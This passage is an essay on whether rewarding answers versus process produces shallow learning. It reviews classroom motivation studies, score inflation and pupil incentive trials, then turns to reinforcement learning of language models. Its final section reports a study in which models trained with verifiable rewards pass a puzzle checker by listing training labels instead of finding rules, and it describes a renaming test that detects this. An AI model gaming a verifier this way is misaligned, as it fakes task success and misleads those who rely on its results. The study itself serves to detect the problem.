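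The pupils took a multiple-choice test of facts and an open-ended test of concepts a week before and a week after the lessons. The open-ended test asked them, for example, to explain why a harvest mouse couldn't climb a tree. Both groups improved on both tests. The teacher's behaviour made no detectable difference to the gains in factual knowledge, but it accounted for about 30% of the variation in how much pupils improved on concepts. That corresponds to a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations between the two groups' average gains, which is very large for such a short intervention.

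The result agrees with Grolnick and Ryan's, but it is weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of pupils. Each condition had only two classes, so one lively or unruly class could make a big difference to the results. The teacher also knew which treatment each class was getting. Because choice, marks, deadlines and tone all changed together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

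The controlling teacher mostly controlled the process. The treatment included marks, but also instructions about how to work and praise for following them. Hofferber and colleagues also describe controlling teachers in general as giving explicit instructions for how to perform a task. So the experiment is at least as much a warning against prescribing the steps as against rewarding results. Marton's experiment supports the same warning, since putting questions between the sections of a chapter to tell students how to read made them remember less.

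But more freedom does not always help. In a small experiment with a seventh-grade science lesson on motion, letting pupils choose procedures made no difference, and pupils who got less support for thinking independently learned significantly more. The researchers had predicted the opposite. This may be because pupils new to a difficult subject need to know what to think about, even if they also benefit from feeling free.

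### Grades and comments

Grades differ from comments both in the information they give and in how they make pupils feel. In *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, Butler (1988) tried to separate these effects. She randomly assigned twelve fifth- and sixth-grade classes in Israel to receive comments, grades, or both, and analysed the work of 132 pupils from the top and bottom quarters of their classes. The pupils made words out of letters and took tests of creative thinking, such as inventing uses for an object.

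In the first session, they expected no feedback. Two days later, they got their feedback, did similar tasks and expected the same kind of feedback again. A few hours later, they received it and did a last set of tasks, knowing that nobody would evaluate them. The table shows their average scores for creative thinking in the first and last sessions.

| Feedback | High achievers | Low achievers |
|---|---|---|
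| Comments | 19.4 → 25.0 | 10.3 → 14.3 |
| Grades | 19.7 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 8.5 |
| Grades and comments | 18.7 → 15.0 | 10.1 → 9.2 |

Pupils who got only comments improved, and those who got grades did worse, even if they received comments as well. Interest followed a similar pattern. By the last session, high achievers who got grades had also lost interest, though most of their grades were good. Butler suggests that they had been working to show how able they were and no longer had a reason to when the grades stopped.

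The advice in the comments does not by itself explain why they helped, because pupils who received both a comment and a grade had the same advice. Each comment praised one thing and suggested an improvement, such as thinking of more long words. When the suggestion was to write more long words, over 90% of pupils who had received only comments did so, compared with 35% of those who had also received a grade. Most pupils in the combined group could remember their grade, but fewer than half could recall any part of the comment. The grade seems to have drawn their attention away from the advice.

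Grades also affected how pupils earned their points. Pupils got one point for a short word and two for a long one. In the second session, high achievers who expected grades scored about as well as those who expected comments, but pupils expecting grades wrote more short words and fewer long ones. Butler interprets this as choosing the easiest way to get the reward. This resembles a shortcut, although short words were legitimate answers.

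The comments were also about results. They gave the number of words or ideas a pupil had produced and the kind to add, but didn't assess how the pupil had thought of them. So the experiment compared two kinds of feedback on results, and the comments worked well. It also provides little evidence about understanding a school subject, because a pupil can make words out of letters without learning any concept. The experiment had no group without feedback, so the decline after grades might partly reflect boredom with the tasks.

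Butler didn't think cognitive evaluation theory fully explained her results. She thought the comments were at least as controlling as praise that had reduced interest in an earlier experiment by Ryan, yet they kept interest high. She preferred to distinguish between *task involvement*, where a pupil concentrates on mastering the task, and *ego involvement*, where the pupil concentrates on looking able. The grades followed a curve from 40 to 99, and Butler told pupils that the grades showed how they had done relative to their classmates, so it is hard to know whether a mark without that comparison would have done the same damage.

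### The dispute over rewards and interest

Researchers have argued for decades about whether rewards reduce interest. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce published a meta-analysis that found little harm. Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1999), which covered 128 experiments. In a typical experiment, researchers reward some people for doing a puzzle, stop the rewards, and then measure how long people continue with the puzzle when they are free to do something else.

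| What the person received | Time spent by choice | Reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking part | −0.40σ | −0.15σ |
| Reward for completing the task | −0.36σ | −0.17σ |
| Reward for performing well | −0.28σ | No significant effect |
| Positive feedback | +0.33σ | +0.31σ |

These figures support the theory, since feedback that conveyed competence increased interest while other rewards reduced it. But they don't show that rewards for results are especially harmful, since those did slightly less harm on average than rewards for merely taking part. Deci and colleagues argue that this is because a reward for good performance is controlling but also shows people that they did well.

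Only people who do well get that consolation. In the few studies where people got less than the full reward because they performed less well, the time they chose to spend on the activity fell by 0.88 standard deviations. Most school prizes and grades also give some pupils less than others. Deci and colleagues conclude in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001) that tangible rewards substantially undermine intrinsic motivation and that the 1994 analysis was seriously flawed.

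Cameron, Banko and Pierce disagreed in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (2001). They found that rewards increased the time people chose to spend on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, they found that rewards did harm when they were tangible, expected and only loosely tied to how well people did. When the reward depended on the level of performance, interest either rose or was no different from that of unrewarded people.

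Both sides found that praise tends to help and that a promised prize can reduce interest in something people already enjoy. They disagree about how much this loss of interest matters in schools, where many pupils start out bored, and about rewards for performing well. Neither side's evidence shows that rewarding results is worse than rewarding other things.

Bardach and Murayama (2025), in *The role of rewards in motivation*, argue that both can be right because the effect of a reward depends on how far a pupil's interest has developed. In their account, a pupil notices a gap in what they know, looks for the answer and enjoys finding it. The new knowledge makes further learning more attractive because it raises new questions and makes the subject seem more important and the pupil feel more capable.

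A bored pupil may never start this cycle, but a sticker or a prize could get them to do enough work to find the subject interesting. Once the cycle has started, a conspicuous reward may interrupt it by making the pupil wonder whether they are working only for the prize. Bardach and Murayama therefore suggest that rewards shouldn't stop too early or go on too long.

They admit there is little evidence for this change from working for rewards to working out of interest. They cite an experiment in which people offered a bonus expected to enjoy a task less but enjoyed it more, although another study found the opposite. They also cite a study in which people who had been paid to exercise continued to exercise more after the payments ended. These findings are encouraging, but exercise and brief tasks are very different from years of mathematics. A proper test would follow pupils with different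 initial levels of interest and stop the rewards at different times.

This whole dispute is about interest, and a pupil can lose interest in a subject while still understanding it. Concluding from these findings that rewards make learning superficial means assuming that a loss of interest reduces understanding. Grolnick and Ryan found lower interest and poorer conceptual learning together, but that alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

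### Setting pupils a goal

In other experiments, researchers give people goals instead of prizes. They typically tell some participants to learn how to solve a type of problem and others to do better than their classmates. These experiments test mastery and performance goals directly. Researchers assign the goals at random, which avoids the problem that keen students may choose different goals from other students.

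Utman combined 43 such comparisons from 24 studies and found that mastery goals had an average advantage of 0.53σ. The advantage was larger for college students (0.68σ) than for pupils in grades 3 to 6 (0.43σ). Utman suggests that younger children care less about how they compare with others.

Four of the studies used both simple and complex tasks. Mastery goals made almost no difference on the simple tasks (−0.03σ) but had a large advantage on the complex ones (1.18σ). This fits the idea that pressure does little harm to memorising but damages deeper thinking. But the figure for complex tasks rests on only five comparisons. Two come from experiments on understanding a text, one by Grolnick and Ryan and the other by Benware and Deci. The other three involve creative tasks, such as inventing uses and writing.

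Three of the comparisons on reading comprehension and one on subtraction went against the average, favouring performance goals by between 0.93σ and 1.60σ. Those tasks are closer to ordinary schoolwork than making a collage, the task with the largest advantage for mastery goals.

*A meta-analysis of induced achievement goals* (Noordzij, Giel and van Mierlo, 2021) covers much more data, with 235 effect sizes from 90 studies and 11,247 participants. It distinguishes between goals of doing well and goals of avoiding failure, and the table includes only goals of doing well.

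| Comparison | Difference in task performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery goal against performance goal | +0.29σ | 0.11 to 0.46 |
| Mastery goal against no assigned goal | +0.21σ | 0.01 to 0.42 |
| Performance goal against no assigned goal | −0.08σ | −0.29 to 0.13 |

A mastery goal helped a little, but a performance goal was not clearly worse than no goal. The evidence that encouraging people to learn does some good is therefore better than the evidence for the classroom argument that pressure for results does harm. However, the groups without an assigned goal varied a lot, and some people in them may have been trying to impress the experimenter anyway.

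It is also unclear how far even this small advantage applies to schools. The 11 studies in educational settings averaged an advantage of 0.20σ, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.43. The advantage was reliable for adults (0.35σ) but not for children under 12 or teenagers. Few studies covered younger people, so this doesn't show that mastery goals fail to help them. Results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. Explicitly assigning a goal produced an advantage of 0.62σ. Creating a general atmosphere of learning or competition, which is closer to what a school does, produced an advantage of 0.16σ that wasn't reliable.

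Van Yperen, Blaga and Postmes (2015), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of situationally induced achievement goals*, reached a similar conclusion from 79 effect sizes and 3,482 participants. Mastery goals led to better performance than performance goals, particularly when people expected no feedback and had no time pressure. Exams usually involve both feedback and time pressure, so the advantage of mastery goals may be smaller in exams.

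All three meta-analyses of performance mostly cover how well people did tasks such as solving anagrams, spotting patterns and shooting basketballs. A higher score on these might come from effort, concentration or a lucky choice of strategy, so it is seldom evidence that someone has understood anything. The meta-analysis by Rawsthorne and Elliot (1999) looked at how such goals affect intrinsic motivation, so it doesn't measure understanding either.

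A performance goal is also different from a reward for results. These studies are relevant if rewards for results make pupils want to outdo each other, as grades on a curve probably do, but the studies don't test whether rewards have that effect.

### A thousand physics problems

Students may learn little from practising to get the right answer, even if they never feel anxious or competitive. Physics teachers have studied this closely because their students can often calculate correctly while holding mistaken beliefs about how things move.

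In *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems* (2002), Kim and Pak studied Korean university students who had prepared intensively for entrance exams and had each solved an estimated 300 to 2,900 textbook problems. The students had little trouble with formulas or mathematics, but many still had well-known misconceptions about basic mechanics. Those who had solved more problems did not understand mechanics noticeably better.

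The study shows that extensive practice can leave misconceptions in place, which is a reason not to assume that enough practice will eventually produce understanding. It doesn't show that practice caused the misconceptions. The study was small and had no comparison group, and every student had already solved hundreds of problems. The first few hundred may have helped a great deal. Weaker students may also have done extra problems because they were struggling, which would hide some of the benefit of practice.

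In *Peer Instruction* (1997), the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur describes finding a similar gap within a single exam. One question was a standard calculation of the current and voltage in a circuit with batteries and resistors. Another showed a circuit with identical light bulbs and a switch and asked, among other things, what would happen to each bulb's brightness when the switch closed. The bulb question needed hardly any mathematics, and physicists tend to find it easier. Students averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the calculation and 4.9 on the bulb question.

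A student can do the calculation by writing down the standard equations for a circuit and solving them. This method is sound and, unlike crossing out sixes, also works on circuits with different numbers, but it helps much less when the question has no numbers. Many of Mazur's students had therefore learned only part of the concept. They had a reliable procedure but could not apply the physics behind it to a question that looked different.

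Mazur's course had rewarded students for solving standard problems, so this is some evidence that people learn what they are tested on. But traditional physics exams often give marks for working too, and a student who writes out the right equations would also earn those marks. Marking the steps would therefore not have revealed the gap in understanding that the question about the bulbs exposed.

### When scores rise faster than learning

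*Score inflation* is a rise in test scores that exceeds the improvement in what the test is supposed to measure. Researchers usually look for it by comparing a test that has consequences with another test of the same subject that has none:

$$\text{inflation} \approx \text{gain on the high-stakes test} - \text{gain on the other test}.$$

Daniel Koretz and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991). A large American school district had replaced one commercial test with another. Third-graders' average mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year, then returned to the old level over the next few years as teachers got used to the new test. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils who had not been prepared for it. They scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when it was the district's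 official test. The district's pupils had apparently become better at the new test and worse at the old one, with little overall improvement in mathematics.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found the same problem across a whole state. Scores had risen dramatically on Texas's own test, which carried serious consequences, but the gains were generally several times smaller on a national test with no consequences for schools. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour also appeared to be closing quickly on the state test but growing slightly on the national one.

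*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2005) examined a Chicago policy that required pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum test score to move up and allowed schools with low scores to be put on probation. Mathematics and reading scores rose sharply compared with both earlier trends and other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils did no better on a state exam that carried no such consequences. Jacob analyzed individual questions and attributed the gains to skills specific to the test and to greater effort. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies, which didn't count under the policy.

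A gap between scores on two tests can have causes other than inflation. The tests may cover different topics, and pupils may not try as hard when nothing depends on the result. If so, they may have learned more than their scores on the second test suggest. But a difference in topics alone is hard to square with Koretz and colleagues' result, where scores fell on a test that pupils had once done well on. The comparison can also miss inflation, because the same tricks may work on both tests if their questions are similar.

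Teachers can respond well to a high-stakes test, for example by teaching for longer or teaching better. They can also shift time towards the material that the test includes. Coaching goes further and teaches pupils to exploit details such as the usual format of a question or the kinds of wrong answers they can rule out. A pupil who relies on the usual format has learned a shortcut in the strict sense.

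Score inflation can happen without anyone losing interest or feeling anxious, because teachers decide how to spend the lesson and pupils learn what they are taught. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, in which rewarding what is easy to measure draws attention away from what is hard to measure. Much of this evidence concerns rewards and penalties for schools, so we can infer less from it about how an individual pupil would respond to the same reward.

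### How much of the claim survives

High stakes can raise scores much more than they raise learning. This is the best-supported part of the claim, because the evidence comes from large numbers of pupils in real schools and includes tests that nobody had taught to. It is also fairly clear that students can become good at standard problems while misunderstanding the subject, though the physics studies don't show how much of this is due to rewards.

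The evidence that pressure itself makes pupils learn superficially is weaker. In separate experiments, Grolnick and Ryan and Hofferber and colleagues found that controlling conditions hurt conceptual learning more than rote learning, but the samples were small and the interventions brief. The larger literature on goals finds a modest benefit from aiming to learn and no clear harm from aiming to do well. It is reasonable to believe that a harsh, graded test can reduce understanding, but not that every reward for results will do so.

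None of these experiments compared a reward for correct answers with a reward for sound steps while keeping everything else the same. To do that, researchers could randomly assign pupils to earn marks for either answers or working, and present each kind of mark in either a controlling or an informative way. They would then test the pupils on problems with the same structure but unfamiliar features. If pressure causes superficial learning, pupils given controlling marks should do worse whatever the marks are for. If the choice between rewarding answers and steps matters, pupils marked on their working should do better under both kinds of presentation. Experiments that pay pupils for their work or their results come closer to this comparison, but they mostly measure test scores.

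## Does rewarding students' work instead of their results do better?

Economists have come closer than psychologists to testing process rewards against outcome rewards. In several experiments, they paid some pupils for inputs, such as reading and practice, and others for outputs, such as test scores. But an input, such as reading a whole book or attending for two weeks, is much bigger than a step in a solution, and none of these experiments paid pupils for the lines of their working.

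### Cash for books, tests and grades

Between 2007 and 2011, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer and his colleagues ran large trials in low-performing American city schools. In each city, they randomly chose which volunteering schools would offer payments, then compared pupils' scores on tests that carried no payment. In the table of average effects, the Washington figures come from Allan and Fryer's *The Power and Pitfalls of Education Incentives* (2011) and the Houston figures from *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* by Fryer, Devi and Holden (2012).

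| City and grade | What earned money | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2 | Reading a book and passing a quiz on it ($2) | +0.01σ | +0.08σ |
| Washington, 6–8 | Attendance, behaviour and three other things each school chose (up to $100 a fortnight) | +0.14σ | +0.10σ |
| Houston, 5 | Mastering a mathematics objective ($2) | −0.08σ | +0.08σ |
| New York, 4 | Scores on ten tests (up to $250 a year) | −0.03σ | +0.06σ |
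| New York, 7 | Scores on ten tests (up to $500 a year) | 0.00σ | −0.03σ |
| Chicago, 9 | Course grades (up to $2,000 a year) | −0.01σ | −0.01σ |

Only the two Houston effects are statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet Fryer's 2010 working paper, *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, concluded that paying for inputs raises achievement and paying for outputs doesn't. Fryer's 2011 article of the same title is much more cautious and reports no detectable effect on test scores in any of the three cities it covers.

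The article leaves out Washington, whose results had been part of the case for rewarding inputs. It also combines the results of two reading tests in Dallas, one taken in English by pupils in regular classes and the other in Spanish by pupils in bilingual classes. The working paper kept the two apart because their scores were distributed too differently to combine, and emphasised the gain of 0.18σ on the English test. In the article, a gain of 0.17σ in English and a loss of 0.12σ in Spanish nearly cancel, leaving a gain of 0.01σ.

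Neither version establishes whether paying for inputs works better than paying for outputs. The 95% interval for the combined Dallas result runs from about −0.12σ to 0.15σ, so the true effect could be a worthwhile benefit or a real loss. Inputs and outputs were also tested in different cities, with pupils of different ages earning different amounts. Allan and Fryer still continued to recommend paying for inputs.

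The Spanish result, if it isn't chance, is a small warning about rewarding work. Pupils in the bilingual classes did more of the rewarded work, reading 15.3 books on average against 9.9 in the regular classes. Fryer suspects that books in English displaced the academic Spanish that the weakest of these pupils were struggling to learn.

In New York, the payments didn't raise scores even on the tests that earned money. Seventh-graders in the paid schools scored 0.12 standard deviations lower than the others on the last paid mathematics test. Surveys showed little sign that the money had reduced pupils' interest. This differs from the failure the classroom argument predicts, which is better results with less understanding.

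### When pay for work goes wrong

The Houston trial paid pupils and their parents for each objective the pupil mastered, and offered teachers bonuses. Pupils practised on worksheets and proved their mastery by passing a short computer test. Pupils in the paid schools mastered 1.09σ more objectives than pupils in the other schools, but did only 0.08σ better on the state mathematics test.

Allan and Fryer attribute this to the quizzes, whose topics didn't closely match those of the state test. Whatever the cause, most of the gain on the rewarded measure didn't carry over to a broader test of the same subject. Researchers look for this gap when they suspect score inflation, and it appeared here with students who were rewarded for their work instead of their results.

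The loss in reading fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that paying for one task draws attention from others. The loss fell mainly on weaker pupils, who ended the year no better at mathematics than similar pupils in schools without payments, and 0.17σ worse at reading. A year after the payments stopped, they were behind by 0.22σ in mathematics and 0.17σ in reading. Stronger pupils improved in mathematics and did no worse in reading.

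Fryer and colleagues think the weaker pupils worked harder than usual, saw little improvement and concluded that they lacked talent. In partial support, they report that pupils who scored lower in the first year than the number of objectives they had mastered would suggest did worse the following year than pupils who scored higher than expected. But a disappointing score can also reflect unmeasured difficulties, so the comparison doesn't establish what the pupils believed.

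### Paying for practice in Mumbai and Pune

Hirshleifer's trial offers a better comparison because it tested both kinds of reward in the same schools and on the same material. It covered 45 classrooms of fourth- to sixth-graders, most of them from poor families, in Mumbai and Pune. Every class used the same mathematics software on tablets for two units of about six weeks each. In each unit, the pupils worked through practice modules and then took two tests a few days apart.

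Pupils in some classrooms earned points for progress on the modules, pupils in others earned points for correct answers on the first test, and a third group earned nothing. Under either scheme, a pupil could earn up to about 200 rupees a unit to spend in an online shop on items such as erasers and chess sets. Hirshleifer measured learning with a second test, for which nobody earned anything. Payment for that test might have made pupils try harder on the day, or cheat, without having learned more.

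The table shows the gains over the unpaid classrooms.

| Measure | Paid for practice | Paid for the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery of the practice modules | +0.52σ | +0.01σ |
| First test | +0.52σ | +0.37σ |
| Second test, unpaid for everyone | +0.58σ | +0.24σ |

The 0.24σ gain from paying for the test is not statistically significant in most of the analyses, but it is a significant 0.35σ in one that compares each pupil's scores over time. The 0.34σ advantage of paying for practice over paying for the test is significant either way. Pupils paid for practice also did at least as well on the first test as those paid for the test.

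They don't seem to have spent much longer on the modules. But they got more questions right at the first attempt, so they needed fewer questions to finish a module, which suggests that they concentrated harder. Pupils paid for the test did no more on the modules than unpaid pupils, even though the modules covered exactly what would be on the test.

About a quarter of pupils missed the second test, mostly because teachers had given them easier work. The share was similar in all three groups, so the absences probably don't explain the difference. A more important limitation is that both tests drew their questions from the same pools as the modules. The experiment therefore shows that pupils learned what they had practised, but not whether they could apply it to other kinds of questions.

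The rewarded "input" was also a measure of mastery rather than effort. To complete the main part of a module, a pupil had to get eight of the last ten questions right at the first attempt. Hirshleifer acknowledges that this could be called an intermediate output. Rewarding time was the obvious alternative, but pupils could have logged in and done something else. That concern was reasonable, since observers often saw them playing games or using the tablets' cameras during lessons.

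This makes the result harder to apply to models. If a six-week unit is like one solution, each module is like a step, and the more successful payment is like a process reward. But if each practice question is like one training problem, that payment is an outcome reward, because the software checked only the answer. The second reading is closer to RLVR, in which a verifier checks each practice answer straight away, and it implies that developers who use outcome rewards already do what worked in India.

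The software also made shortcuts difficult. It used new numbers for each question, and pupils had to type their answers instead of choosing from a list. Pupils who relied on a trick like crossing out the sixes would rarely have got eight out of ten questions right.

### Goals and praise

Encouraging people to work may help even without payment. *Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (Clark, Gill and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with about four thousand students on an introductory economics course at an American university. In one, the researchers asked about half of the students, chosen at random, to set goals for their grade and exam scores. In the other, they asked some students to set goals for how many online practice exams they would complete.

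The goals for practice exams raised the number of practice exams students completed by 0.10σ and their total points in the course by 0.07σ, though the effect on points was only marginally significant (p = 0.086). The goals for grades and scores had a smaller effect that could easily be due to chance.

Clark and colleagues warn against directly comparing the two kinds of goal, since each experiment had its own comparison group and students in the first had to download the practice exams. The benefit of the practice goals came almost entirely from men. For women, the estimated effect on course points was slightly negative and close to zero. Still, the results are in the same direction as Hirshleifer's. They also depended on someone choosing a useful task, since a goal to copy out the textbook might have increased copying and little else.

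Teachers can also reward work by praising it. In six studies, reported in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, Mueller and Dweck (1998) praised children for either intelligence or effort after a success. Fifth-graders praised for intelligence cared more about performance goals than those praised for effort. After a later failure, they also gave up sooner and enjoyed the task less.

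Yue Li and Timothy Bates repeated the experiment in three studies with 624 children in China and got very different results, according to the education blogger Didau. Progress Focused's *Growth mindset debunked not so much* (2020) defends the original experiment and argues that researchers who repeat a study often have too much freedom in designing and analysing it. The original finding is too uncertain to rely on heavily here. It is also only loosely relevant, because praise for intelligence is a comment on the child, not a reward for a correct answer.

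### Impatience and not knowing what works

Researchers have two main explanations for why paying for work might do better: students give too much weight to the present, which economists call *present bias*, and they don't know how effort leads to results.

Both fit into Hirshleifer's model, in which a pupil weighs the payments $p_m$ for mastery $M$ and $p_y$ for test performance $Y$ against the cost $c$ of effort $e$. With a factor $\beta$ added for how much a later payment counts today, the pupil works until

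$$\frac{dM}{de}\left(p_m + \beta\,p_y\,\frac{dY}{dM}\right) = \frac{dc}{de}.$$

The left side is what a little more effort earns, directly through practice and indirectly through the test. Present bias makes $\beta$ smaller than 1. A pupil who doesn't know how much practice helps has to guess $dY/dM$. Suppose a pupil values a later payment at 70% of its amount and thinks practice raises test scores by only a fifth as much as it really does. The payment for the test then motivates this pupil only 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% as much as it would a patient, well-informed pupil, while the payment for practice keeps its full effect.

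Hirshleifer measured present bias before the trial by offering pupils choices between earlier and later rewards. About 16% were less patient about a week's wait starting today than about one starting next week. Paying for practice helped these pupils by 0.28σ more than the others. But it also helped the others a great deal, so present bias can't be the whole explanation.

The best evidence that pupils don't know how to raise their scores comes from interviews with twelve New York pupils and their families. The pupils were excited about the money. When a class exercise at one school asked pupils to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously to take the paid tests every day. But when interviewers asked pupils how they could earn more, they talked about reading the questions carefully or checking their answers. None mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for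 help.

Twelve pupils is a small sample, and Fryer lists other possibilities, such as tests that depend too much on luck or pupils who can't improve without better teaching. Hirshleifer also looked for signs that being paid to practise taught pupils what works. Pupils who switched from being paid to practise to being paid for the test in the second unit did not clearly do better than those paid for the test all along. They may have benefited from practising harder without noticing that it helped.

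Present bias has no obvious counterpart in RLVR. Under an outcome reward, GRPO gives an early step as much credit as a late one. Some reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, but at a rate the developer sets.

The other explanation has a closer counterpart in model training. Just as a pupil with a disappointing test score has to work out which habits caused it, a training algorithm with a single reward for a long solution has to determine which steps led to it. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*. Scoring each step makes it easier, as paying for practice did for pupils.

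But a model has far more attempts to learn from. Suppose a good step raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 60%. With $n$ attempts that include the step and $n$ that don't, the standard error of the difference in success rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{n}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

For the 10-point difference to be twice its standard error, $n$ must be about 200, or 400 attempts in all. A New York pupil who took ten paid tests a year would need forty years to make that many attempts, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote hundreds of times that many solutions. The comparison is optimistic because solutions differ in many steps at once and the same step may rarely recur. Even so, not knowing what works is probably a smaller handicap for a model than for a pupil.

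Credit assignment is also a reason to expect step rewards to speed up learning, but faster learning isn't necessarily deeper. A pupil who knows exactly which steps earn marks may still learn them by rote.

### When the teacher supplies the method

Directing pupils' steps closely can make their learning shallower. In *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) taught 128 eighth-graders about density with a worksheet about clowns on buses. Each of three companies packed clowns at its own density into two buses of different sizes. One group of pupils learned the formula for density first and applied it to the buses. The other had to invent a "crowdedness index" that would work for every company, and learned the formula only after several such exercises.

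The next day, the pupils redrew the worksheet from memory. They later solved ordinary word problems, and three weeks after the lessons they had to describe the stiffness of some trampolines. Stiffness is a ratio, like density, but nobody had taught them about it.

| Measure | Formula first | Invention first |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios reproduced in the drawing | 52% | 76% |
| Word problems solved | 75% | 70% |
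| Ratios used for the trampolines | 23% | 54% |

The difference on the word problems could easily be chance, but the other two are reliable. Both groups could therefore use the formula, but the pupils who had tried to invent it were more than twice as likely to apply the idea to something new. A second experiment with 120 pupils gave nearly the same result. In that experiment, the pupils who learned the formula first did better on the worksheets during the lessons (92% correct against 85%), so a teacher who judged the two methods by classwork would have chosen the one that led to worse transfer.

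Video recordings suggest why. Pairs of pupils inventing an index switched their attention between companies about 20 times, compared with 6 times for pairs who had the formula. Pairs with the formula tended to fill it in for one company and move on to the next, with no need to look for what the companies had in common.

Of the classroom experiments, this one comes closest to testing for a concept in the strict sense, because the trampoline task kept the structure and changed everything else. But the experiment didn't vary any reward. The researchers also carefully designed the examples to reveal the ratio, so the result doesn't show that pupils should work everything out alone. Schwartz and colleagues note that studies favouring explanation first have mostly involved teaching multi-step procedures, for which explaining first may well be better.

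Other studies support the broader idea. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found a moderate advantage for students who tried problems before being taught the method. Kapur calls this *productive failure* because students often fail at first but learn more from the lesson that follows.

*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), a news release from ETH Zurich, describes a university course in which about 60% of the students chose to try difficult exercises before five key lectures each semester. Their pass rate was 20% higher than the course's usual 55%, but students who volunteer for extra work would probably have done better anyway.

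These experiments are evidence against giving pupils a method, which is closer to training a model by imitation than by process reward. A grader that accepts any sound step lets a model find its own method, but it could discourage that search if it penalizes false starts. Under the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues, a pupil who tried two bad indexes before finding a good one would lose credit for everything from the first bad index on, while a pupil who copied the formula into each row would get full marks.

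## Do rewards for correct answers make models learn shortcuts?

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on the same logic puzzles about trains, changing only the check that earned the reward. Their paper, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, also introduces a simple test of whether a model's answer is a general rule or a shortcut.

### Sorting trains

Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, including features such as colour, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, for example that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. A program runs the rule and checks whether it picks out all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones.

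A model can pass this check without finding a rule by listing each train's label, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". GPT-5 sometimes wrote the list in the form of a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that particular car, until every eastbound train was covered. Neither kind of answer is useful for classifying a new train.

To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues give every train and car a new name, leave colours and other features alone, and run the model's original answer on the renamed puzzle. Let $V(H,T)=1$ if answer $H$ sorts the trains in puzzle $T$ correctly, and let $T'$ be the renamed puzzle. The answer is a shortcut if

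$$V(H,T)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad V(H,T')=0 .$$

The rule about red cars still works after the trains are renamed, because renaming doesn't change the cars' colors. The list fails because it includes train 0, and no train has that name anymore. The names are incidental here, and the structure is the relations between trains and their cars.

A model could still pass the test without finding the pattern if it listed each eastbound train by its features, such as "a short red car and a long blue one", and joined the descriptions with "or". Failing the test is therefore strong evidence of a shortcut, but passing it is weaker evidence that the model found the pattern.

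### Which models listed the labels

The researchers gave each model 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The table shows some of the models, with 500 puzzles in each half. "Solved" means the answer still worked after renaming.

| Model | RLVR | Solved, levels 11–20 | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 64% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Presumed | 59% | 1 | 82 |
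| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | Presumed | 37% | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | Presumed | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | Presumed | 8% | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 7% | 3 | 10 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The models trained without RLVR produced no shortcuts. Some of them solved almost none of the harder puzzles, so failing at a task doesn't by itself lead a model to list labels. Helff and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR.

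That conclusion is somewhat oversimplified. GPT-5-nano produced about three-quarters of the shortcuts, and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR produced none. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models make a better comparison because they had the same training setup, except that OLMo-3.1 had more RLVR. It produced 13 shortcuts, and its predecessor produced none.

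Shortcuts were much more common on hard puzzles, with 458 in the harder ten levels and 40 in the easier ten. They also increased with effort, meaning how much reasoning the model wrote before answering. GPT-5-mini produced 0 at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (the paper's totals and breakdowns sometimes differ by one). But extra effort mostly helped, raising the number of real solutions on the harder puzzles from about 85 to 295 between low and high effort.

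The models seem to have listed labels as a fallback. GPT-5-nano found real rules for 99% of the easiest puzzles but listed labels for 74% of those in the hardest tier. It had learned to look for a pattern, at least in simple cases, and to list labels when it couldn't find one. An outcome reward can favour this combination over looking for rules alone.

### The same training with a better check

Finished models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy when its answer worked on the original puzzle and the other when its answer worked on the renamed one.

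With the ordinary check, the model's scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, scores on the original puzzles kept rising while scores on the renamed ones levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

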